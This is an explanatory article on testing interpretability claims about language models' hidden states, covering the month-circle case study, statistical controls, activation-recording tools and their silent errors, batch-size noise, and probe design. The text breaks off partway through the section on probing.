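# Testing claims about what happens inside existing AI models: recording activations, analysing representations and measuring their geometry

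## What does it mean to test a claim about a model's hidden states?

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and calculates how likely each word or word fragment in its vocabulary is to come next. In doing so, it produces many intermediate numbers, grouped into long lists that researchers call hidden states or activations. Interpretability is the branch of AI research on what a trained model has learned and how it reaches its outputs. Much of this research involves recording hidden states, looking for patterns in them, and changing them during a run to see how this affects the output.

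Engineers choose a model's structure, training text and training procedure, but nobody decides in advance what the numbers in its hidden states stand for. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) put it in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". Any statement about what a hidden state means is therefore an empirical claim that can be wrong.

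In a well-known example of such a claim, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) reported in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that two openly available models, GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, arrange their vectors for the twelve months in a circle, in calendar order. They also reported that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use such circles to work out, for example, which month comes six months after August. A person could do the same sum by counting round a clock face. Later work supports some of what they reported and casts doubt on the rest.

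### How a transformer turns text into vectors

Nearly all current language models are transformers, and *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) sets out their arithmetic in full. The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it looks up a fixed list of numbers, called an embedding. In Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model used in several of the month and weekday studies, the list has 4,096 entries. This list is a vector, which one can treat as the coordinates of a point in 4,096-dimensional space. At this stage the vector for "August" is the same in every sentence.

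The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (32 in Llama-3.1-8B), each containing an attention block and a feed-forward block, or MLP. The attention block moves information between positions. For each token, it computes weights over that token and the earlier ones, then takes a weighted sum of transformed copies of their vectors. This lets the last word of "six months after August is" pick up information from "six" and "August". The MLP processes each position separately and consists of thousands of neurons. In the standard design, each neuron computes a weighted sum of the incoming numbers, applies a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies a fixed output vector by the result.

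Both blocks add their output to the vector that was already there. Write h(ℓ) for the vector at one position after layer ℓ, a(ℓ) for what the attention block contributes and m(ℓ) for what the MLP contributes. Then, leaving out a rescaling step called layer normalisation,

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ − 1) + a(ℓ) + m(ℓ),

and so h(ℓ) equals the embedding h(0) plus everything that the blocks up to layer ℓ have added. This running total is the residual stream. A hidden state, in the sense that matters here, is the value of the total at one layer for one token. After the last layer the model multiplies the vector at the final position by a large matrix, which gives one score per vocabulary item, and converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one.

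Each block adds its output to the residual stream, where it stays unless a later block cancels it. This makes hidden states harder to interpret, because a researcher may be able to read a property at layer 20 that no block has used or changed since layer 5.

The individual numbers also come without labels. A single neuron often responds strongly to several seemingly unrelated concepts, which researchers call polysemanticity. Most claims about hidden states therefore concern directions, planes or curved shapes in the whole space, such as a circle of months.

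### Ordinary models and models designed for readability

Researchers can test these claims on a model that people already use, without building a new architecture, so the findings are about that model and not a laboratory substitute. However, nothing in the model's design guarantees that its internal structure will be readable, because training rewards good predictions whether the internal arrangement is tidy or muddled. Barez and colleagues add that a concept in a model need not match any category for which people have a word, and that a direction which controls some behaviour may be only one of several structures behind it. If a search for a property finds nothing, the property may be absent, or it may be represented in a form that the method was not designed to detect.

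The alternative is to train a model for readability from the start. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, did this at OpenAI by forcing most of a model's weights, the adjustable numbers that training sets, to be zero. In their sparsest models about one weight in a thousand is nonzero, so each neuron connects to few others. In ordinary "dense" networks, as OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) explains, each connects to thousands. On simple Python tasks, the part of the network that performs the task was roughly 16 times smaller than in a dense model of comparable quality. One such part, which closes a string with the right kind of quotation mark, has 12 nodes and 9 connections. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that many single weights in such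 models can be explained, unlike those in dense models. But for a given capability, weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run, and Gao and colleagues could not easily scale them past tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them readable. At a fixed size, models with more zeros make worse predictions. A milder scheme limits the number of active neurons instead. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a five-layer model on children's stories, with only 8 of 8,192 neurons per layer active at once. They found that making activity eight times sparser requires a model about 2.3 times as wide to predict equally well. Neither approach has produced anything near a frontier model, so for the systems people use, the only option is to analyse what training produced.

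### Four kinds of claim

The claim that a model places the months on a circle and uses the circle to add combines assertions that need different evidence.

The weakest kind is a claim of presence, meaning that some rule can recover the property from the hidden states. In the months example, a researcher who sees only the vector can tell which month the text named. This is close to trivial at the word "August" itself, because its embedding already differs from that of "July". It becomes informative at the last token of the question, because the month can only have reached that position through attention. If the rule did no better than guessing on new questions, that would count against the claim, at least for that kind of rule.

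A claim of form is about how the property is arranged. In this case, the claim is that the vectors for the twelve months, in some plane, lie near a circle in calendar order, with December next to January. A straight line with December and January at opposite ends would refute it. A stronger version of the claim is that the points on the ring between the months are meaningful too. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this version on the days of the week, which form a similar ring. When they moved an early-layer hidden state around the ring at constant speed, the output barely changed near each day and changed quickly between days. The weekday vectors behaved like seven separate states arranged in a circle, and the curve through them was largely an interpolation.

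A claim of sharing is a claim that two models represent the property in the same way. For the months, the circle in one model should match the circle in another, and match better than it would with the month names scrambled. The evidence for this is good, but it may mean less than it seems to, because two models can share the circle simply by learning from ordinary text. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, found the circle in large language models and also in simple word embeddings, which learn only from how often words occur near one another. They proved that the circle forms if the frequency with which two months appear together depends only on the interval between them. The leading coordinates of the learned vectors are then sine and cosine waves of the calendar position, and a sine paired with a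 cosine traces a circle.

A claim of use is the claim that a property, in the stated form, helps to produce the output. In the months example, it is the claim that the model uses the circle to get from August to February. Correlation between hidden states and months cannot establish this, because a property can be present in the residual stream without affecting the answer. The researcher has to intervene by changing the hidden state and checking that the answer changes as predicted.

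For Llama-3.1-8B, the claim that the model uses the circle to add months looks false, although the claims about the presence and form of the months hold up. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found a circle at the word that names the month. But the model combines the month and the offset at layer 18, at the last token, and they found no circle for the answer there. One appears reliably only at layers 22 to 25. In between, the model computes an ordinary sum, six plus eight, and later layers convert the 14 into February. When they transplanted the relevant part of the hidden state from "6+8=" into a question about months (patching), the model tended to answer February. Engels and colleagues had their own intervention results on other models, and the two findings may be compatible, since the circle could carry which month the question names while the addition runs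 in a different format.

Researchers do not always distinguish these claims. Barez and colleagues, for instance, define a "feature" as a geometric structure that both predicts a concept and causally matters to it, so calling something a feature already implies that the model uses it.

### Claims that can fail

Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argued in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* that much interpretability work built intuition without making claims that a result could contradict. Researchers would show a striking picture of what a neuron responds to, and readers would feel they understood the network. Their strongest example is saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly drove a network's decision. Adebayo and colleagues had shown in 2018 that many saliency methods give nearly the same map after all the network's weights are replaced with random ones.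 They also showed that the maps often resemble the output of a simple edge detector, which doesn't use the network at all, and so look right to people, who also find edges important.

They proposed sharpening a hypothesis step by step, and the same steps apply to the months example. "The circle is fundamental to how the model handles dates" is too vague to disprove. "If the circle matters, we should find one" can be disproved, but finding a circle tells us little about what it does. "If the model needs the circle, erasing the plane it lies in should lower accuracy on month questions" specifies an experiment and a causal role for the circle. A strong version also predicts the size of the effect and includes a baseline and a rival hypothesis. Rotating the month's vector by 30 degrees in the plane of the circle should move the answer by one month, and rotating it by 60 degrees should move it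 by two. As a baseline, an equally large change in a random plane should have much less effect. The rival hypothesis is that the model adds ordinary numbers, in which case inserting the sum 14 should produce February whatever the circle looks like.

The complaint still applies. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) grant that research with interventions states more refutable hypotheses than older work did. But they judge that many current interpretations fall short, because the intervention affects several behaviours, works on one input but not on a similar one, or is one of several that explain the behaviour equally well.

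### Chance, controls and the size of the search

Even a well-stated claim can pass its test by accident, especially when the data have many dimensions. Suppose we have one average vector for each month, which gives twelve points with 4,096 coordinates each. With so many more coordinates than points, we can almost always find a linear rule that maps the months onto a perfect circle in calendar order, or just as easily in alphabetical order. A good fit to the data used to find the rule is therefore no evidence for the claim.

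This is why researchers keep held-out data. Gupta and colleagues collected 49,678 short web excerpts ending in a weekday, used 16,879 of them to locate the weekday plane, and ran their analysis on the other 32,799. The choice of held-out data determines what is tested. Using new sentences about the same twelve months tests whether the rule depends on the wording. To test the circle, researchers could fit it to eleven months and predict where the twelfth lies.

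A null control runs the same analysis where the claimed effect should be absent. Engels and colleagues had observed that phrases for early or late times of day shift a weekday's vector towards the neighbouring day, as if the ring of weekday vectors encoded continuous time. Gupta and colleagues saw similar shifts of up to about 6 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. But "very rainy", which has nothing to do with the time of day, produced shifts of similar size, so the small shifts don't by themselves show that the ring encodes continuous time.

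The permutation test is a null control in numerical form. Suppose a researcher has a score for how well the positions of the months match the calendar. To learn whether the score is high, the researcher shuffles the month names among the twelve points, computes the score again, and repeats this K times. Then

p = (1 + number of shuffled scores at least as high as the observed one) / (K + 1).

If four of 999 shuffles do as well as the real labels, p is (4 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.005. Adding one to each number counts the real labelling as one of the arrangements that chance could have produced, so p can never be zero, and with 99 shuffles it cannot fall below 0.01. The value estimates how often a match this good would turn up if names and positions were unrelated, not the probability that the claim is false. The shuffle has to keep each month's sentences together, because shuffling the labels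 of individual sentences breaks up the cluster that each month forms, and then almost any real labelling looks impressive, whether or not the months form a circle. A small p also doesn't show that the model uses the circle. The simple word embeddings of Karkada and colleagues could pass the same test, although they do not add months.

The last difficulty is multiple comparisons. Seven points can stand around a ring in 360 different orders, ignoring the starting point and the direction of travel, so random points have a 1 in 360 chance of matching the order of the week in any one plane. But a researcher who looks at every pair of the five directions of greatest spread, in each of 32 layers, looks at 320 planes. If the planes were independent, random points would match the order of the week in at least one of them about 59 percent of the time. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the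 real figure is lower. A chance match is much less likely with the twelve months, which have almost 20 million possible orders, provided the researcher accepts only a perfect order.

The simplest correction for multiple comparisons divides the threshold for p by the number of comparisons. When the comparisons overlap, a better correction repeats the entire search inside every shuffle and compares the best real score with the best shuffled ones. Both require a full count of everything the researcher tried, which is hard to reconstruct afterwards. This is one reason for preregistration, which means writing down the layer, the plane and the score before seeing the test data.

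## What can be recorded from a running model, and at what cost?

To find out whether Llama-3.1-8B arranges the months in a circle, a researcher needs the hidden states the model computes while processing questions such as "What month is six months after August?" The software reuses the memory holding these vectors a moment later, so recording them means copying them before then. Recording a few hundred questions takes minutes on one graphics processor (GPU), while recording a few billion tokens takes a cluster of servers and tens of terabytes of disk. At either scale, a mistake can produce vectors that look normal but come from the wrong place in the model.

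### The steps of a recording

The basic tool is the hook, a short function that the researcher attaches to one part of the model. PyTorch, the programming library that most open models run on, calls the function whenever that part finishes computing and passes it the result, which the function can copy or overwrite. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of overwriting in which a hook sets three neurons in one MLP of Llama-3.1-8B to 10, and the model then completes "The truth is the" with a word such as "lie".

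The researcher first chooses which layers and tokens to record. Recording only the word that names the month would have missed the addition that Feucht and colleagues found at the last token. If nobody knows where a property is represented, it is safest to record every layer at every token for a small set of texts. Layer numbers often cause confusion. Qwen3-4B has 36 layers but 37 hidden states per token, because the list of hidden states starts with the embedding. Python counts from zero, so `hidden_states[18]` is the output of the eighteenth layer, but `layers[18]` is the nineteenth layer.

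The next choice is the hook point, the exact place within a layer where the recording is made. A hook can copy the residual stream, what the attention block or the MLP adds to it, or numbers inside those blocks. Project DMX's *Beyond Hidden States* compares two recorders on Qwen3-4B. A feature of vLLM, a widely used program for serving models to many users, saves the 37 hidden states of each prompt token. The project's own recorder, DMI, makes about 438 copies in each pass through the model and stores about 13 times as much data per token. Neither records the attention weights, because fast attention code never writes them out in full.

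The researcher then runs the text through the model and copies the chosen vectors from the GPU's memory to the computer's main memory and on to disk. Each vector needs a label with its source text, token position, layer and hook point, along with the model and software versions, numerical precision and batch size (how many texts the GPU processed together). The versions, precision and batch size matter because each can change the recorded values.

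### The storage arithmetic

The size of a recording before compression is

bytes = tokens × layers × width × bytes per number,

where the width is the number of entries in a hidden state. Twelve months and twelve offsets give 144 questions. At about ten tokens each, with 32 layers, a width of 4,096 and two bytes per number, every hidden state of Llama-3.1-8B for the whole experiment takes 377 megabytes, which fits on any laptop.

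In *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*, the interpretability company Goodfire describes recording one layer of a much larger model, the open, trillion-parameter Kimi K2 Thinking, over 3 billion tokens. Goodfire wanted the data to train a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks hidden states down into entries from a large learned dictionary. The compressed recording took about 33 terabytes. The model card for *Kimi K2 Thinking* lists 61 layers and a width of 7,168. At two bytes per number, one token at one layer takes 14,336 bytes, so 3 billion tokens take 43 terabytes, and compression would have saved about a quarter. All 61 layers would need 2.6 petabytes raw, or about 2 petabytes if they compressed equally well.

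At roughly four bytes per token, 3 billion tokens of text take up 12 gigabytes, and the vectors from a single layer take up some 3,600 times as much space. Instead of storing the vectors, it is therefore often cheaper to keep the text and run the model again, or to analyse each vector as the model produces it and keep only the result.

Running the model again also takes GPU time. Goodfire recorded 14,000 tokens per second on a node of eight GPUs. At that speed, 3 billion tokens take about 60 hours on one node or six hours on ten, which is 480 GPU-hours. Goodfire estimates that a naive approach on the same hardware would have taken closer to a week. At 100 tokens per second, which it gives as a typical speed for unoptimised code, the job would take most of a year.

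Much of the gain came from not making the GPU wait for a slower device. The software first copied each batch of vectors to a reserved area of the GPU's fast memory, and the model kept running. A separate process then moved the copy to main memory, and another compressed it, sorted the vectors by document and wrote them to disk.

### Why fast servers make recording harder

Goodfire built its recorder into SGLang. Like vLLM, SGLang is an inference server, a program designed to answer as many requests as possible on the available GPUs. The server first processes all the tokens of the prompt together (prefill), then produces the answer one token at a time (decode), which is much slower per token. Goodfire already had its texts, so it needed only prefill.

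In a simple research script, the hidden states come in a block with one row per text. Servers instead combine tokens from whatever requests are waiting at each step, and they split long prompts into chunks that they process in separate steps. Khatri (2026) describes the bookkeeping this requires in *Undercurrent*, a library for running probes on live traffic. Suppose one step processes 600 rows: 512 from a long document whose first 1,024 tokens were processed earlier, 87 from a new question, and one from an answer in progress. Counting from zero, row 3 holds position 1,027 of the document, and row 512 holds the first token of the question. The layout changes at the next step. An error of one row would attach each vector to a neighbouring token without making the numbers look wrong.

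Large models also run on several GPUs, each of which holds a slice of the weights and computes part of every result. A hook that runs before the GPUs add their parts together records an incomplete vector, and one that runs on every GPU afterwards records the same vector once per GPU. Goodfire recorded the residual stream just after this addition. vLLM-Lens, a vLLM plug-in that Alan Cooney developed and the UK government publishes, also records after the addition, and from only one GPU.

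Precompiled execution graphs also interfere with ordinary hooks, which run in Python code. To save time, a server can capture a sequence of GPU operations once and replay it without returning to that code. These graphs help mainly during decoding, so Goodfire did not use them.

Some servers also rearrange the arithmetic. In vLLM's version of Llama, each layer postpones its last addition to the start of the next layer and passes on two vectors, the MLP's output and the running total. Khatri points out that a naive hook takes the first of the two. The researcher then believes they have h(18), in the notation of the transformer equation, but they have m(18), which has the same number of entries.

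### The recording libraries

Until recently, most researchers recorded activations using Hugging Face's Transformers, the standard code library for open models, which is convenient but slow. Developers are now building recording tools into inference servers, partly because companies have found uses for hidden states in production. *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (2026) lists monitoring, steering and faster text generation among these uses, and calls access to internal states a new requirement for serving systems.

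TransformerLens, long a common starting point for this research, used to reimplement every model it supported. Adding an architecture took considerable work, and any deviation from the original code could introduce bugs. Version 3.0 keeps the Hugging Face code and puts uniform hook points around it (Larson, 2026, *TransformerLens 3.0*). At its release in April, it supported 48 architectures and 9,000 models but lacked the earlier option to spread a model over several GPUs.

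nnsight works with any PyTorch model. The user writes ordinary Python that reads or changes internal values, and the library runs this code at the right moments of the model's own computation. The same code can run on NDIF, a shared service that hosts large open models for researchers. As Dumas (2025), in *nnterp*, describes, nnterp sits on top of nnsight and gives the parts of different models the same names, so that a script written for GPT-2 also runs on Llama. Its version 1.3.0 still lacks vLLM support and ready-made access to the intermediate vectors inside attention, both of which Dumas lists as wanted features.

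interp-engine comes from Neuronpedia, a website for exploring what researchers have found inside models. Lin (2026), in *Introducing: interp-engine*, describes it as a layer over vLLM with 34 standard hook points. On the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash he reports more than 40 times the throughput of Transformers. When both ran the Jacobian lens, a method for translating hidden states into words, interp-engine finished about seven times sooner with the same outputs.

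| Tool | What it reaches | Model coverage | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransformerLens 3.0 | Embeddings, attention, MLPs, normalisation, whole layers | 48 architectures, 9,000 models | Runs the Hugging Face code |
| nnsight 0.8.4 | Any module's inputs and outputs, and gradients | Any PyTorch model; larger ones through NDIF | Depends on the code underneath: Hugging Face, vLLM or NDIF |
| nnterp 1.3.0 | Inputs and outputs of layers, attention and MLPs; attention weights on some models | More than 50 model variants | Close to nnsight |
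| vLLM-Lens 1.1.0 | Residual stream | Open models up to a trillion parameters | About 20 percent slower than vLLM alone |
| interp-engine v1 | 34 standard hook points | More than 50 validated models | Over 40 times Transformers on one large model |

Most of these speed figures come from different models and machines, so they can't be used to rank the tools. vLLM-Lens's own benchmark compares several tools on the same task. Each tool generated 1,000 completions for prompts from the Alpaca instruction dataset, using the 30-billion-parameter model OPT-30B on a single GPU, and recorded one layer of the residual stream at every token. vLLM-Lens was 8.1 times faster than Transformers with plain hooks, 10.6 times faster than nnsight's vLLM mode (version 0.6.3) and 44.8 times faster than TransformerLens. For tools without automatic batching, the batch size started at 512 and was halved until the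 run fitted in memory.

They ran all these tests on Isambard, the computing cluster they had optimised their own tool for, and they warn that this may have favoured it. The nnsight figure is also out of date. In a provisional test, a development version of nnsight matched vLLM-Lens on one GPU and was 1.9 times slower on four. The current nnsight release, 0.8.4, dates from 23 November 2026. A researcher choosing a tool today would do better to check which parts of a model each one can access, then time the candidates on their own model. vLLM-Lens is enough for finding a circle in the residual stream, but its user would have to edit the source code to access anything inside the attention blocks.

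IBM's *vLLM Hook* is a narrower option. Its developers report that recording all tokens with it gives results numerically equivalent to those of vLLM's own extraction feature. vLLM's feature has to load a small additional model that takes up GPU memory, but vLLM Hook does not. vLLM Hook also has a faster mode for researchers who need only the last token.

### Errors that raise no alarm

The worst recording errors are the ones that let the program finish normally. Several of them come from updates to the libraries.

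Before version 4.54 of Transformers, the layers of Llama and Qwen models returned their hidden states inside a list-like container, and scripts took item 0 to extract them. In version 4.54, the layers began to return the hidden states directly, so item 0 became the hidden states for the first text in the batch. An old script meant to collect vectors for sixteen questions would then collect them for only one. Dumas reports that the change caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments.

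By default, TransformerLens 3.0 records different activations from GPT-2 than earlier versions did. GPT-2 subtracts the average of a vector's entries before each block reads it, so that average has no effect on the output. Earlier versions therefore adjusted the weights by default so that every block wrote vectors with an average of zero. They also merged some of the normalisation's scaling factors into neighbouring weights. These adjustments preserved the model's predictions but changed many of its activations. Version 3.0 keeps the original weights unless the user asks for the old treatment, and the migration guide calls this the biggest change in behaviour. If a researcher finds the plane of the months with the old version, it may not line up with vectors recorded with the new one, even though both come from GPT-2.

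Padding is an older source of error. To process questions of different lengths together, software pads the shorter ones with dummy tokens. If the dummies go at the end, the last position holds a dummy in every question except the longest. If they go at the start, the last position is right, but the model needs a mask to ignore the dummies. In January 2026, NNsight's developers stopped creating this mask automatically, to save time, so users must now supply it themselves. A user who pads texts by hand and forgets the mask will get slightly wrong vectors, with larger errors for shorter questions.

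Live recording can also lose data. When a probe in the Undercurrent library falls behind, the default setting discards the oldest waiting vectors to avoid delaying users' answers. The library counts the losses and offers a setting that keeps every vector but slows generation. The slower setting is better for research because vectors are lost mostly when the system is busy, so those that remain are not a random sample.

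The software underlying these recordings changes often, so a recording without version numbers is hard to reproduce even a few months later. The *Transformers v5 release notes* list 1,200 changes since the previous minor release, including incompatible changes to how the library loads weights and splits text into tokens. By the end of October 2026 the library had reached version 5.22, according to Releasebot's *transformers Updates & Release Notes* (2026).

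### Rounding and batch size

Even with identical software and text, a hidden state can depend on which other texts the GPU processes at the same time, because they can change the order in which it adds numbers. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains that this order affects the result because computers round after each addition. The format bf16, which many models use, keeps only about eight significant binary digits, so between 256 and 512 it can represent only even numbers. Adding 1 to 256 gives 257, which rounds back to 256, and adding another 1 gives 256 again. Adding the two ones first gives 2, and adding that to 256 gives 258.

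A GPU divides up its sums differently for different batch sizes, and a hosted model's batch size varies with the number of users. The AI company Thinking Machines, quoted in Willison (2025), identified this as the main reason nearly all hosted models give varying answers to the same prompt.

*Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) measured how batch size and number format affect hidden states. Khatri ran Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B with batches of 4, 8 and 16 texts, in bf16 and in two more precise formats, fp16 and fp32. For each text, he computed the distance between its vectors in two runs, divided by the length of the vector. For Llama at the last prompt token, changing only the batch size moved the typical vector by 1.3 percent in bf16 and 0.17 percent in fp16. The ratio is close to the factor of eight expected from fp16's three additional binary digits. In fp32, at least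 99.9 percent of the Llama and Qwen vectors were identical to the last bit.

The noise had no consistent direction and barely affected trained probes, changing only 0.076 percent of their classifications when both runs had the same text. It had a larger effect on measurements that depend on close neighbours. In bf16, each vector's ten nearest neighbours overlapped by about 95 percent between runs. Anyone studying small effects, such as the shifts of a few degrees that Gupta and colleagues examined in the weekday vectors, should therefore hold the batch size fixed or measure the noise first.

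Generated text is a bigger problem, because a tiny difference can change which of two nearly tied words is generated, and the model then continues from a different text. In bf16, changing the batch size altered the first generated token in 2.1 percent of cases, and by the twentieth token, 25 percent of the pairs of runs had different tokens. Where the texts had diverged, 12.9 percent of the probe classifications changed. In fp32, none of the texts diverged.

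fp32 is more precise than bf16 but takes twice the memory, so it is not always an option. fp16 takes no more memory than bf16, but it cannot represent numbers above 65,504, and Gemma-3-4B produces larger ones. In Khatri's fp16 runs of Gemma, 80 percent of the stored arrays contained no valid numbers. Some early-layer vectors for generated tokens looked normal but were also meaningless, because the model had chosen those tokens from invalid scores.

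Goodfire's procedure avoids much of the variation between runs by fixing the text first and then recording activations during prefill. Every later run processes the same tokens, so only rounding noise remains. Thinking Machines has also written GPU code whose results do not depend on batch size. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports that this code reduces the speed of matrix multiplication by about 20 percent and that results can still differ between types of GPU.

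### How validation suites catch errors

nnterp runs a set of quick tests every time it loads a model. They check that each part returns an array of the expected shape, that attention weights sum to one, that changing a hidden state changes the output, and that skipping layers works properly. These tests caught the changed output format in Transformers on the first day. Dumas describes them as sanity checks that subtle bugs can survive, and vLLM's postponed addition shows how. The MLP's output has the same shape as the residual stream, and changing it also changes the model's answer, so a recorder that copied the wrong one could pass both of those tests.

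Catching that kind of error requires a comparison with a trusted reference. TransformerLens 3.0 checks the outputs of its wrapped models against the originals. Lin compared interp-engine's results on more than 50 models with those from other recording tools and from Transformers, and found incorrect outputs in several of the other tools. Undercurrent includes a test that its Transformers and vLLM versions agree. It also will not run on a vLLM release that Khatri has not tested, and it stops with an error if a layer returns something unfamiliar. The recorded vectors have to match as well as the final answers, because a hook that copies the wrong vector does not change the answer.

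A researcher can run a similar check without a second tool. In a model like Llama, the hidden state after layer 18 minus the one after layer 17 should equal the sum of what layer 18's attention and MLP blocks added, apart from rounding. If the hook has been copying MLP outputs instead of hidden states, the two results will differ by much more. The researcher can also run a few questions alone and then in a mixed batch. Each question's vectors should differ between the two runs by about 1 percent in bf16 and hardly at all in fp32, so a larger difference points to a padding or row error.

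### Who can record what

A company that trains a model can record anything in it. Outsiders with the hardware can do the same with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. A model with 530 billion parameters needs about a terabyte of GPU memory just to load at two bytes per parameter. NDIF lets many researchers share one running copy of a model, so they don't each need the hardware to run it. The user's computer sends a description of the experiment, and the service returns only the values the user asked to save.

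In 2024 Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues examined 184 interpretability papers. Of those published since February 2023, 60.6 percent used models that scored below 40 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing earns 25 percent, although much better open models existed. The team suspected that engineering obstacles were part of the reason. Those obstacles have since shrunk. The vLLM-Lens developers ran three lie-detection probes over 371 dialogues on Kimi-K2.5, a trillion-parameter model, in under four and a half minutes on 16 GPUs.

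Commercial interfaces to closed models return the model's answer but not its hidden states. A customer can ask such a model which month comes six months after August, but can't check whether its hidden states arrange the months in a circle. Almost everything known about the internals of these models comes from the companies that own them.

Companies that record from live traffic also have to decide how to handle users' data. For each array, Undercurrent logs only the shape and number format, and by default it removes the prompt text before sending a log to another server. If a company stores the vectors themselves, deleting the text does not make them anonymous. In Llama-3.1-8B, the hidden state before the first layer is a row of the embedding table, so anyone with the public weights can look up each token and reconstruct the prompt.

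## If a probe can read a property, does the model represent it?

After saving the hidden states, a researcher can train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict a property from them, such as which month a question named. If the probe succeeds at the last token of the question, that supports the claim that the property is present in the hidden state there. But a high score is weaker evidence than it seems, because the probe may have learned the task from its own training examples, the input text may reveal the property, or something else, such as text length, may vary with the property.

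### How to build a probe

The standard linear probe computes

p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a single number. The product w·h is the sum of the products of matching entries, and the sigmoid turns w·h + b into a probability between 0 and 1. For Llama-3.1-8B, such a probe has 4,097 adjustable numbers. Training uses labelled examples, say 1 for questions that name August and 0 for the rest, to adjust w and b so that the probe gives the correct labels as high a probability as possible. The model stays fixed. The weights define a direction in the space of hidden states, and the probe measures how far h extends along it.

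A simpler method is to subtract one average from another:

d = (mean of h over positive examples) − (mean of h over negative examples).

The score for a new hidden state is h·d divided by the length of d. Computing this difference-of-means direction involves no fitting, so it is less likely to reflect accidents in the training data. But it doesn't account for how much the hidden states vary within each group, which can make it less accurate. A longer text has one vector per token, so researchers often average the vectors or the scores.

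Researchers usually train a probe at every layer, pick the best layer on a validation set, and report its result on a separate test set. If they picked the layer on the test set, they would be reporting the best of 32 attempts for a 32-layer model. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter version of this procedure at Google DeepMind. The team put each prompt in only one of the training, validation and test sets, and deliberately made the test prompts unlike the others. They trained each probe from 100 random starting points, then used the validation set to choose among the results and to set the alarm threshold.

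Many studies report a probe's AUROC, which is the chance that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A value below 0.5 means the probe usually scores the negative example higher.

### When the probe learns the task itself

Suppose a researcher asks whether a model encodes which months have 31 days. A linear probe trained on all twelve months would probably score close to 100 percent. It would do about as well if the researcher had labelled the months by tossing a coin, because a plane can split twelve clusters in 4,096 dimensions in almost any way. The probe can therefore score well just by memorising the label for each month.

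Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, turned this worry into a measurement. They trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to label each word in a text with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which it kept wherever it appeared. ELMo cannot have encoded these tags, so a probe can get them right only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They then defined

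selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

A linear probe scored 97.2 percent on the real tags and 71.2 percent on the random ones, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 neurons scored 97.3 and 92.8, for a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes are about equally accurate on the real tags, but the larger one can learn almost any assignment of tags to words, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Shrinking its hidden layer to 10 neurons raised selectivity to 16.6 and barely reduced accuracy on the real tags.

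Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one looks best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 percent), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer may be more accurate only because individual words are easier to recognise there.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is unlike real language. It gives the example of "love", which can be a noun or a verb in real sentences but always has the same tag in the control task. The best way to solve the control task is therefore pure memorisation. Low selectivity shows only that a probe could have memorised its answers.

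A control is more informative when it targets the shortcut that the researcher suspects. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether a hidden state from a model's written-out reasoning would produce the right answer when inserted into a run without that reasoning. States from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could have scored well by using position alone. To control for this, the paper also trained probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. The real probes beat these controls by an average of 0.284 in AUROC on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B.

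Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how hard a property is to extract as well as how accurately a probe extracts it. Imagine that Alice and Bob both have the hidden states, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If a probe gives the correct label y a probability of p(y | h), sending that label takes −log₂ p(y | h) bits. That is one bit at a probability of one half and about 0.014 bits at 99 percent. The total is

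description length = −Σ log₂ p(y | h) + the cost of sending the probe.

One way to count the second part is to have Alice send the probe's weights, which takes few bits if a simple probe is enough. The other way is to send only labels. Alice sends the first 0.1 percent of them without a probe, and she and the receiver each train the same probe on those labels. She uses it to compress the next batch, they both retrain on everything sent so far, and they repeat this until all the labels are sent. The total number of bits is small if the probe learns the rule from few examples.

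On ELMo's first layer, a probe with two hidden layers scored 97.5 percent on the real tags and 91.9 percent on the random ones, a gap of under six points. But the random tags took more than five times as many bits to send (470 kilobits against 85). On the input layer below, the probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3 against 93.7 percent), but the real tags still took fewer bits (163 against 267 kilobits). The probe could memorise the random tags, but it needed a more complicated rule to do so.

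### When the text gives the answer away

Hidden states carry information about the input text, so a probe can often read any property predictable from the words. The usual check is to train a second classifier on the text alone, often using TF-IDF, which represents a text by its words and gives more weight to those that are rare in other texts.

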